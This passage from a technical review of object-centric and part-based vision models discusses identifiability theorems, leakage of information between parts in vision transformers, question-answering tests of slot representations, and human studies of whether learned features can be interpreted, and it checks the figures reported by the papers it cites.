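The last row is the most damaging for photographs. Where the left bird's wing covers the right bird's belly, the pixel shows the wing whatever the belly's colour. The belly's effect on the pixel therefore depends on the wing's position, which no sum or fixed product can express. Two identical birds cause a different failure, because swapping their slots gives the same photograph, so f is no longer invertible. In 2023, Brady and colleagues expected that their theorem could be adapted to this case, but left that to future work.

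These theorems also don't cover the decoders in common use. The original slot attention decoder is not additive, because its softmax makes each slot's mask depend on all the others. Models that reconstruct DINO features are even further from the theorems' assumptions, since a transformer mixes information between the patches of neighbouring objects.

*Interaction Asymmetry* therefore turns the theory into a penalty instead of a strict constraint. For each pixel, the penalty sums the products of the attention weights that the decoder gives to different slots. The sum is zero if the pixel attends to only one slot. Together with a limit on capacity, the penalty raised an ordinary transformer autoencoder's score on CLEVR6 from 92.7 to 96.5, measured by an ARI based on which slots affect which pixels. Slot attention with its original decoder scored 97.0, but that decoder could not draw one object's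 reflection in another, while the penalised transformer could.

These results all concern whole objects. They offer no way to find wings, because a wing shares its position with the rest of the bird and irreducibility keeps the two together. They don't guarantee finding attributes either, because the theorems recover each slot only up to an invertible function. The left bird's slot may therefore contain u₁ and u₂ instead of its stripe contrast and size.

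### LinSlot's theorem for attributes

Gandhi and colleagues prove a result about the inside of a slot. To LinSlot's sum of contributions fⱼ(cⱼ) from M attribute blocks, they add Gaussian noise and four conditions:

- The blocks are independent, and each follows a mixture of Gaussians, with one cluster for each value, such as red, blue or green.
- Each fⱼ is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of flat pieces.
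- The blocks fit into the slot: M × d_block ≤ d_slot, where d_block and d_slot are the lengths of a block and a slot.
- No attribute has as many values as two others combined: Kᵢ ≠ K_u × K_w, where Kᵢ is the number of values of attribute i.

Clusters make the rotation detectable. If z₁ and z₂ each cluster around −2 and 2, there are four clusters at the corners of a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees moves them to (±2.83, 0) and (0, ±2.83). Whenever u₁ is near 2.83, u₂ must be near 0, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent and the right axes can be identified from the data.

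The fourth condition prevents blocks from merging. With 3 shapes and 8 colours, a block that represented both shape and colour would have 24 clusters, so it could be mistaken for a third attribute with 24 values.

The theorem states that the blocks are identifiable up to translation and permutation if the slots are fixed. The proof also leaves the blocks' scale undetermined.

The counting step in the proof seems to need a further assumption. Suppose colour and shape each have four equally common values at the corners of a square, so that each block holds two numbers that are independently high or low. If we swap one number from the colour block with one from the shape block, both new blocks still have four values, and if the fⱼ are linear, the new blocks add up to the same slots. Every stated condition holds, but each new block mixes colour with shape. Requiring that no block can be split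 into independent pieces, a condition similar to irreducibility, would exclude this case.

The experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions either. On CLEVR-Easy, LinSlot uses 8 blocks of 192 numbers for a slot of 192, so the blocks together are eight times too large. Position also varies continuously instead of forming a few clusters. Gandhi and colleagues take the small differences between seeds as a sign that the analysis is effective, but the theorem cannot explain them because its conditions do not hold.

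The requirement of fixed slots is a serious limit, because in practice a network has to learn the slots. The object theorems don't remove this limit, because they determine a slot only up to an arbitrary invertible function, and such a function usually turns a sum of attributes into something that isn't a sum. Gandhi and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole process to future work.

### Sparse dictionaries

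A sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder, so the counterexample x = Az would apply to it without the sparsity constraint. If every patch contains exactly one of two concepts, the patch features lie on two lines through the origin. With two dictionary vectors and one active latent per patch, exact reconstruction requires the vectors to point along those lines.

If a larger dictionary is already known, it gives each patch a unique description when every set of 2K dictionary vectors is linearly independent, where K is the number of active latents per patch. If a patch had two descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K vectors that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. For DINOv2 features with 768 dimensions, this condition requires K to be at most 384.

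The dictionary itself is unique only if the concepts also occur in varied combinations. If stripes and bellies always appear together in the same proportion, their patches lie on one line, and nothing in the images can separate the two concepts.

These arguments assume exact reconstruction and known numbers of concepts and active latents. In practice, sparse autoencoders reconstruct their inputs imperfectly, and users have to guess both numbers. A wrong dictionary can also have a lower training loss than the true one, because merging latents reduces the sparsity penalty.

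*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves a weaker kind of uniqueness, for groups of latents instead of single ones. For example, a bird's position affects both its beak pixels and its wing pixels, while the beak's colour affects only the beak pixels. Under the paper's conditions, the true factors shared by both sets of pixels do not depend on any learned latent that affects only one set. This guarantee is based on which latents influence which observations. A top-K autoencoder instead limits how many latents are active on a patch, so the result does not show that such an autoencoder has a unique dictionary.

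The disagreement between seeds does not prove the opposite. Training may simply stop short of a best solution that is unique.

### True factors and recognisable ones

Even a complete guarantee would apply to the factors that generated the images, which people may not recognise. Suppose a bird stands in front of a plain white wall and casts a shadow on it. Because the bird and its shadow share a position and no other slot affects their pixels, they are one object under the 2023 theory. A model that puts both in one slot has recovered the true scene, but a person asked to name the slot's region would probably say "bird" and treat the shadow as a mistake.

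Conversely, a model can miss the true factors and still be easy to understand. Let z₁ and z₂ now be the logarithms of a bird's length and height, suitably scaled. After a turn of 45 degrees, u₁ measures overall size (the logarithm of length times height), and u₂ measures how tall the bird is for its length (the logarithm of height divided by length). People understand these as readily as length and height. No collection of images could show which pair the simulator used, but this would not matter for interpretation.

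## Do the discovered regions and slots contain what they appear to show?

The identifiability theorems hold only under strict conditions. For a trained model, the usual evidence is a photograph with each discovered region shown in its own colour. For the two birds, the left bird's wing might be coloured orange and its beak green. A reader will probably assume that the vector behind the orange region describes only the wing.

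Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, use the term "locality assumption" for a slightly weaker version of this, in which the vector for a part mainly encodes information about the matching image region. Suppose a classifier recognises a species from the "beak" vector. If that vector also encodes the colour of the legs, "it recognised the beak" is a wrong explanation, however well the green region fits the beak. Leakage is the presence of such outside information in a part's vector.

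### How attention spreads information between parts

In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch adds information from other patches to its own vector:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that patch i gives to patch j, and v is a learned linear map. The other operations in a layer work on each patch separately, so only this step moves information between patches.

Suppose a patch feature has two numbers, one for wing colour and one for beak colour. A wing patch starts as (w, 0) and a beak patch as (0, b). If the wing patch gives the beak patch an attention weight of 0.1 and the value map v leaves vectors unchanged, the wing patch becomes (w, 0.1b). A linear classifier can then recover the beak's colour exactly by multiplying the second number by 10, so even weak attention can leak a lot of information. Averaging over all the wing patches does not remove this information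 if they all attend to the beak.

Most part discovery methods apply their masks after the network has computed the patch features, an approach Aniraj and colleagues call late masking. The mask determines which patch features are averaged, but those features already contain information from the rest of the object.

### Predicting the head from the wing

Aniraj and colleagues measured leakage by testing how well one part's vector predicts another part's attributes, such as bill shape from the wing. They used PDiscoFormer to divide the birds in CUB and the faces in CelebA into parts, then trained a linear classifier on each discovered part's vector to predict the attributes of every part. They grouped 248 bird attributes into seven body regions and 32 facial attributes into eight regions.

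Their score, part specificity (PS), compares the right parts with the wrong ones. For an annotated part g, such as the head,

PS_g = (average mAP of the discovered parts that match g) − (average mAP of the others)

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a classifier ranks images that have an attribute above images that lack it. If head vectors predict head attributes with an mAP of 0.40 and the other vectors predict them with 0.37, the head's specificity is 0.03. The final score is the average specificity over all annotated parts.

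A low score can come from real correlations between parts instead of leakage. For example, black-winged birds may tend to have black heads. Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with early masking, which gives each part its own copy of the network's summary token, a vector that collects information from the patches. Attention in every layer then connects only patches and tokens of the same part. Anything the wing vector predicts about the head must therefore come from real correlations or from the outline of the wing mask. The table gives the specificity for all nine networks.

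| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
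| SelfPatch | 0.047 | no summary token | 0.056 | no summary token |
| Segment Anything (SAM) | 0.017 | no summary token | 0.094 | no summary token |

With late masking, a matching part predicts an attribute only slightly better than a wrong one. Early masking raises the score for every network where the two can be compared. Aniraj and colleagues report that it rises about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but the averages in their table rise about twofold and sevenfold. Birds probably gain less because the colours of a bird's head and wings occur together more often than facial attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling.

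The four networks at the bottom come from work on keeping information local. With late masking, SelfPatch scores highest of all nine networks on birds and SAM scores highest on faces, but on faces both score far below what other networks achieve with early masking.

The comparison changes the features used as well as the masking. Late masking averages patch features, while early masking appears to use the summary token. This difference could explain a small gap, such as MAE's on birds, but hardly the gaps on faces.

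Chest X-rays need a different test, because a fracture or a patch of fluid can appear in many places. For each X-ray with a given finding, Aniraj and colleagues took the discovered part that predicted the finding most strongly and checked whether it touched the region a radiologist had outlined. This is a generous test, since any overlap counts as a hit. For RAD-DINO, an encoder specialised for chest X-rays, the share of hits was 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. The largest improvement was for pneumothorax (air around a lung), from 0.40 to 0.90, but every score for this finding is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that the test included only about ten images of it.

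### Isolating the parts during training

Aniraj and colleagues then built early masking into a model with two stages:

1. A frozen encoder computes patch features for the whole image. The model sorts the patches into parts, using most of PDiscoFormer's constraints and learning from attribute labels.
2. A second transformer starts again from the image patches and processes each part separately, with no attention between parts. Each part's vector gives a score for every attribute, and the parts with the highest scores count most in the prediction.

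The masks between the stages are difficult to train. Hard masks, which assign each patch to exactly one part, prevent leakage but give the first stage no signal that a part should grow. Soft masks give that signal but leak some information. The best version computes the prediction with hard masks and the training signal with soft ones, a technique called a straight-through estimator. In the table, ARI measures how well the parts match annotated points, and the last column is the share of hits on X-rays.

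| Model | Birds, ARI | Birds, PS | Faces, ARI | Faces, PS | X-rays, hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 50.3 | 0.035 | 49.5 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 42.0 | 0.046 | 69.4 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.0 | 0.052 | 80.3 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 73.9 | 0.056 | 97.5 | 0.167 | 0.76 |

Leakage can make the masks worse. If a few patches already contain information from the whole head, a model can predict the head's attributes without marking the rest of it. A part that is isolated from the rest of the image has to cover everything the prediction needs. On X-rays, every version except the straight-through one often concentrated its parts on the left lung and ignored the right.

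The ARI values are not comparable with earlier ones, because Aniraj and colleagues merged the annotated points into groups that match the attribute labels, and their model trains on those labels. They also replaced one of PDiscoFormer's penalties; with the old one, the two-stage model reached only 62.3 on birds and 76.9 on faces. Part specificity is also an imperfect measure, since soft masks scored as high on faces as the strictly isolated version.

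The two-stage model processes 143 images per second, compared with 310 for the first stage alone. Isolation lowered the mAP for facial attributes from 72.0 to 63.5, but for birds only from 34.7 to 34.2. Adding the scores of both stages gave 73.9 for facial attributes and 36.3 for birds, better than either stage alone, so Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the combined score includes the first stage, which leaks, so isolation is guaranteed for only part of the prediction.

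### How much part-based classifiers depend on leakage

A classifier might contain leaked information without using it. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested this on classifiers that present each decision as a sum of evidence from image regions. They encoded each region by itself, first with the trained weights and then after retraining the last layers with the regions isolated. The table gives the percentage of CUB bird images classified correctly.

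| Classifier | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

ProtoPNet and ProtoViT compare regions with learned examples of parts, and even after retraining they remain about 29 and 67 points below their original accuracy. Isolating regions hardly lowers SOP's accuracy because SOP already encodes its groups of features separately. PDiscoFormer recovers almost all its accuracy with retraining, so it used information from outside its parts but didn't need most of it. Some of the large initial drop in accuracy must also come from the unfamiliar input, since only SOP had processed regions alone before.

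Tomczyk and colleagues also edited the images. When they painted over a part with the average colour, the evidence PDiscoFormer attributed to it was still 66% of the original. When they blurred the part instead, it was 108%. Across the five part-based classifiers they tested, between 62% and 108% of the evidence remained, depending on the classifier and the kind of edit.

The IsoPartFormer classifier encodes each part alone and allows attention between parts only in separate terms that it credits to a named pair, such as head and wing. When all the parts in the same model could attend to one another, removing the other parts changed a part's evidence by about 20%. With isolation, the evidence did not change. The choice of parts was the same in both cases, so attention between parts caused the difference. Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on the three collections compared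 in most detail.

Neither study tested slot attention or sparse autoencoders, but both methods often start from the same kind of patch feature. A slot is a weighted average of patch features, so a slot that covers only the left wing can also contain information about the beak.

### What overlap scores miss

IoU and ARI cannot detect any of this because they compare only regions. Replacing every slot vector with random numbers after the model has produced its regions would leave both scores unchanged.

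They also don't show whether several slots share one object. Locatello and colleagues considered this harmless for a plain background, but it is a more serious problem for a real object. Suppose one slot covers the left bird exactly but holds only its colours, while the slot on the branch holds the bird's shape. The outlines would look perfect, but editing or removing the bird's slot would leave part of the bird behind.

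Overlap scores also penalise real parts if the annotators labelled only whole objects. Suppose the left bird covers 2,000 pixels and a method splits it cleanly into a head of 400, a wing of 600 and a body of 1,000. The body has the highest IoU with the bird, at 0.5. A slot that covers the whole bird and 2,000 pixels of branch also scores 0.5, even though it merges two objects.

*Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) proposes versions of ARI, similar to precision and recall, that separate these cases. If we simply count pixel pairs, all the pairs that the first method groups belong together, but it groups only 38% of the bird's pairs. The second method groups all the bird's pairs, but half the pairs in its slot pair a bird pixel with a branch pixel. Whether a split is a mistake depends on the task, so it can't be determined from either number.

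### Slots as the eyes of a language model

A more direct way to find out what slots contain is to use them. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (2024) tested slots on questions about three artificial and two real-world image collections, with models trained for that purpose. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, wanted to avoid retraining for each new set of questions. (This is not the Singh who developed SysBinder.) They gave the slots to a language model as its only view of the image:

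1. Train a small network to translate slot vectors into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words.
2. Train this network and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions, most of them about images.
3. Ask questions from existing collections without further training.

They did this separately for each slot model and for two language models, Phi2 and Qwen2-7B. For comparison, they replaced the slots with random noise as a lower reference point and with all 196 patch features from DINOv2 as an upper one. On GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, Phi2 answered 38.2% correctly with noise, 53.9% with the best seven slots and 57.8% with DINOv2. The score with noise is high because the wording of a question often gives away a likely answer. The seven slots gave about 80% of the improvement over noise that the 196 patch features gave.

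The best slots came from the researchers' own model, mFRESA, which reconstructs the image, its DINOv2 features and a description of its edges. Slots did less well on NaturalBench, which pairs images and questions so that the answer changes with the image and guessing fails. Phi2 scored 0.4% with noise, 4.2% with mFRESA and 8.4% with DINOv2. On yes-or-no questions about imagined changes to a scene, noise led to higher scores than any encoder, including DINOv2, so some question sets are poor tests of vision.

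A correct answer may still come from the wrong slot. Singh and colleagues therefore introduced attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA):

AwGA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) × mIoU(TopK(A_pred), G)

N is the number of questions, and 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. G is the mask of the objects the question is about, and K is the number of those objects. TopK(A_pred) combines the regions of the K slots that most influenced the answer, measured by how much the output changes when a slot changes slightly. The older grounded accuracy (G-Acc) uses the predicted mask regardless of which slots influenced the answer.

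For example, K is 1 for the question "What colour is the left bird's belly?" The question scores 1 if the answer is right, one slot covers the left bird exactly, and that slot had the most influence. If the branch slot had the most influence instead, the question scores 0, even though the answer and the outline are both correct. If two slots each cover half the bird, the score is at most 0.5.

The table gives results with Phi2, in per cent. All columns except the first come from 10,000 GQA questions for which Singh and colleagues made object masks with the segmentation model SAM 2.

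| Slot model | All GQA, accuracy | Mean IoU | Accuracy | G-Acc | AwGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 49.7 | 50.5 | 60.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| DINOSAUR with DINOv2 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 11.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 52.2 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| SPOT | 51.1 | 53.8 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
| mFRESA | 53.9 | 56.9 | 67.6 | 39.2 | 13.9 |

AwGA is only about a third of G-Acc for most models, so the most influential slots often lie outside the object in question. The exact level means little because it depends on the measure of influence. With another common measure, mFRESA's score falls from 13.9 to 9.5.

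Better object discovery scores did not reliably mean more useful slots. FT-DINOSAUR, which fine-tunes its encoder, outlined objects best but answered fewer questions correctly than the older model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Singh and colleagues compared mean IoU on COCO with accuracy on another question set, VQAv2, for four models that share the DINOv2 encoder. They found a rank correlation of −0.2, but four models are too few to show a trend either way. For all eight slot models on the questions with masks, they report weak positive correlations between mean IoU and accuracy, 0.35 with Phi2 and 0.50 with Qwen2-7B, but the values in their table give about −0.3 with both language models.

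AwGA does not completely resolve this. With Phi2, its ranking of the eight models is close to the ranking by mean IoU (rank correlation 0.88) but very different from the ranking by accuracy (0.17). It therefore mostly measures where the influential slots lie, and reflects little of how much useful information they hold. Singh and colleagues also trained the language model only once for each encoder, so differences of a point or less between models may be due to chance.

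### Have segmentation models made slots unnecessary?

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models already separate objects well enough, and that the field should measure progress by testing for the benefits that motivated slots, such as coping with unfamiliar scenes and learning from few examples. The paper found little evidence for those benefits in earlier work.

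To support the first claim, they compared slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on the artificial scenes of MOVi-C and MOVi-E. HQES was trained on about 151,000 images and SAM on 11 million, and neither was trained on MOVi scenes. The table gives foreground ARI, then mBO.

| Method | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 24.2 |
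| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 / 44.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 / 65.4 | 87.2 / 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 / 73.5 | 84.7 / 69.7 |

Segmentation models score highest on both metrics, and their lead is by far the larger on mBO, which rewards tight outlines. Masks don't come with vectors, so OCCAM, a procedure by Rubinstein and colleagues, computes one for each object. It cuts the object out of the image, puts it on a grey background and passes it through an ordinary encoder such as CLIP. This is early masking applied to whole objects, so the pixels of the branch cannot affect the bird's vector.

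Rubinstein and colleagues tested OCCAM on image collections whose backgrounds mislead classifiers. On Waterbirds, CLIP classified 83.6% of the hardest group of images correctly. HQES masks raised this to 96.0% and FT-DINOSAUR masks to 92.1%. But to decide which mask showed the bird, OCCAM used the true label, picking the mask for which the classifier gave that label the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues say this measures the quality of the masks and isn't a method for practical use. When OCCAM chose the mask by the classifier's certainty instead, the HQES figure on Waterbirds was 86.8%. On another collection, ImageNet-9, accuracy fell from CLIP's 91.9% to 88.6%. Separating the objects is therefore easier than selecting the relevant one, which remains an open problem.

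The cut-out objects are also useful for checking datasets. CounterAnimals contains photographs of the same animals on typical and unusual backgrounds, and CLIP does 15 points worse on the unusual ones. Removing the backgrounds with HQES masks left a gap of 8.5 points, so the photographs with unusual backgrounds must also be harder for other reasons.

Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to insist on learning without labels. They point out that infants learn about objects from motion and depth as well as from still images. They also explain why other researchers rely on object discovery scores. In a simulator, researchers know each object's true position and colour, so they can check whether a slot contains this information. For photographs, they don't have this information, so they decode the slots and check whether each one shows a single object.

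### The case for learned slots

Segmentation models learn where to draw boundaries at least partly from outlines drawn by people, so they cannot be used to test whether objects can emerge from images alone, which was the original question. For this reason, Singh and colleagues compare only unsupervised models, though they accept that discovery scores are a poor guide to usefulness.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can answer questions about new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. The CLEVRTex version holds back 20% of the 192 possible objects for the test and trains on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard). A small transformer answers the questions from either 256 DINOv2 patch features or seven slots computed from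 them. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Layers in the answering model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch features | 2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots | 2 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2 patch features | 5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots | 5 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots help most when the answering model is small. With a five-layer answering model, slots and patch features score within 0.4 points of each other on the hard version of all three artificial worlds, although Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better in harder settings. Slots also compared better with patch features when there were fewer training images. On the easy version of MOVi-C, the larger answering model did better with patch features than with slots only when it had all 40,000 images.

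Having only seven vectors does not explain the gain, because with two layers, seven k-means centres of the same patch features scored 23.5 points below the slots on the easy CLEVRTex questions. But the slot models had the advantage of training on images from each of these synthetic datasets, while DINOv2 was kept frozen.

These results favour slots over patch features, but they come only from artificial scenes. Kapl and colleagues also did not test the method Rubinstein and colleagues propose, which encodes each segmented object as a separate vector.

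Masks also do not identify objects across scenes. *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) compares slots with SAM 2 masks as supervision for models of three-dimensional scenes. One rival method, supervised with the sharper SAM 2 masks, had better clustering scores than the slot-based method. But SAM 2 missed objects that were absent from the first view of a scene unless a person pointed them out, and its object labels did not carry over to other scenes. The slot-based method found such objects without a person's help, and its labels did carry over.

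## Can people predict and name the discovered features?

A slot label that carries over to other scenes is useful to people only if they can work out what it stands for. The same is true of part maps, codebook entries and latents. Researchers test this by showing people examples of a feature and asking them to recognise it, point to it or name it.

### Recognising a group from ten examples

An early test of this kind used groups of whole images. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) sorted ImageNet's training images into 3,000 groups with each of two self-supervised methods, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa forms groups as it trains, while MoCo's groups came from running k-means on its image features. Participants saw ten images from one group, then chose which of two new images belonged with them. One of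 the new images came from the same group and the other from outside it. The share of correct answers measures how learnable the group is. To measure how describable it is, the researchers replaced the ten images with a short description. The study had 25,829 participants.

Laina and colleagues also calculated each group's purity, which measures how consistently its images share one ImageNet class name. A group whose images all have the same name has a purity of 1, and a group spread evenly over 32 of the 1,000 names has a purity of about 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50% with guessing.

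| Groups | Purity | Ten examples, random outside image | Ten examples, image from the most similar group | Description written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| SeLa | 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| MoCo | 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

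People recognised members of groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6 about 97% of the time, nearly as often as members of ImageNet's own classes (99%), even though these groups match no single class name. One group of intermediate purity consisted of babies, but its most common ImageNet label was "bassinet", so comparing it with the labels would have underrated it. The groupings made by SeLa and MoCo resemble each other more than either resembles the ImageNet labels, so both methods seem to find structure that the class names leave out.

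Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when the outside image came from the most similar other group. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a method that makes 3,000 groups from 1,000 classes will produce near-duplicates that nobody could tell apart. But the test is also very easy when the outside image is chosen at random. Someone who has seen ten birds on branches can reject a picture of a volleyball match without knowing what distinguishes this group of birds from the others.

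The automatic descriptions have the same weakness. Laina and colleagues ran a captioning model on every image and chose for each group the caption closest to the others in that group and furthest from those in other groups. These captions were usually only a few points less useful to participants than descriptions written by people. However, the most common caption, "biological species perched on a branch", was attached to 27 SeLa groups and 36 MoCo groups, so it would fit the photograph of the two birds without showing which of those groups the photograph belonged to. The captions also failed on groups whose images shared a material or a shape. For example, a group the researchers would have called "felt material" received a caption about a tennis ball.

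Learnability and describability usually rose together, but in the least pure SeLa groups, people did better with a description than with ten examples (84.2% versus 71.8%). Laina and colleagues explain that words such as "low quality photo" can convey what unrelated blurry pictures have in common better than the pictures do.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

A group either contains an image or does not, whereas a unit in a network has a value for every image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, therefore showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Each unit was a whole feature map from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, averaged over the image.

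Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without any examples, they chose correctly about 50% of the time. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave similar results. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones.

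Borowski and colleagues made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that this choice affects scores. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. With the easiest photographs, people scored about 80% on every network. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved scores, and people scored slightly lower on the newer designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

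They then repeated the test on two networks, taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped steeply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. For example, people who see nine zebras and tigers may learn to expect a unit to fire on bold stripes, but still not know whether it fires on a bird with faint bars on its belly. Example images from the top of the range therefore give people a poor idea of how a unit behaves at lower activations.

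### Succeeding by elimination

Colin and colleagues found another problem with this forced-choice test. A participant can succeed by ruling out the wrong photograph instead of understanding the unit. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer.

To measure the effect, they repeated the test on two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking of 50,000 and keeping the weakly activating ones. People who had learned nothing about the unit should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants in the earlier GoogLeNet test were near chance without any examples, so the scores above 50% probably come from the weakly activating images.

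The baselines change how the networks compare. In the original test, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the networks are nearly tied if each gain is divided by the points available between the baseline and a perfect score. People gained 23 of 40 available points (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%) for ViT-B/32. With either correction, the original three-point lead is not good evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

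### Clicking on a latent and describing it

Colin and colleagues instead used the click and description tasks outlined in the first section. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on class labels, and the other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were the same size as ViT-B. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's patch features and used the autoencoder's latents as the features to be tested.

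The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and, for each photograph, chose the three latents that contributed most to the prediction of a simple classifier built on the network. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different latents. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the checks. Most latents received only one to three clicks, so the results can be used to compare networks but not to rate any single latent reliably. The researchers chose this design because a pilot had shown that testing more features gives a more stable average than testing the same ones repeatedly.

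The correct answer to the click task is a heatmap, which the researchers computed by hiding random parts of the image and measuring how the latent's activation changed. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The localizability score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

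If the mean activation is at the 60th percentile and the click is at the 90th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4, or 0.875. A click at the 30th percentile scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking gives an average score of 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.45 in this example. If a latent fires on one small spot and the mean sits at the 90th percentile, the average is 0.30. The score is therefore not quite the common scale they intended. People also don't click at random. Latents that matter for classifying a photograph probably tend to fire on its main object, so someone who always clicks on that object could often score above 0.5 without understanding the latent. Colin and colleagues report no control with uninformative examples for this task.

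They scored the descriptions in two ways, which together they call semanticity. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between a description and the nine image crops where the latent fires most strongly. Descriptions paired with the wrong latents have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. Participants also rated their confidence in each description from 1 to 5. The table gives the confidence ratings and the median scores for the two tasks, with localizability multiplied by 100.

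| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on class names | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on class names | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scores higher than all four newer networks on both tasks, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the newer networks are less interpretable. The descriptions support this well, since the two networks trained on class names score highest on plausibility and agreement. They also still score highest on plausibility when any of six other image-and-text models replaces CLIP as the judge.

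The clicks give weaker support. ViT-S scored less than a point above CLIP and DINOv3. When the researchers rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest. The choice of latents may also favour the supervised networks. The researchers picked latents for their importance in predicting ImageNet classes, and a network trained on class names is more likely to develop features for nameable objects.

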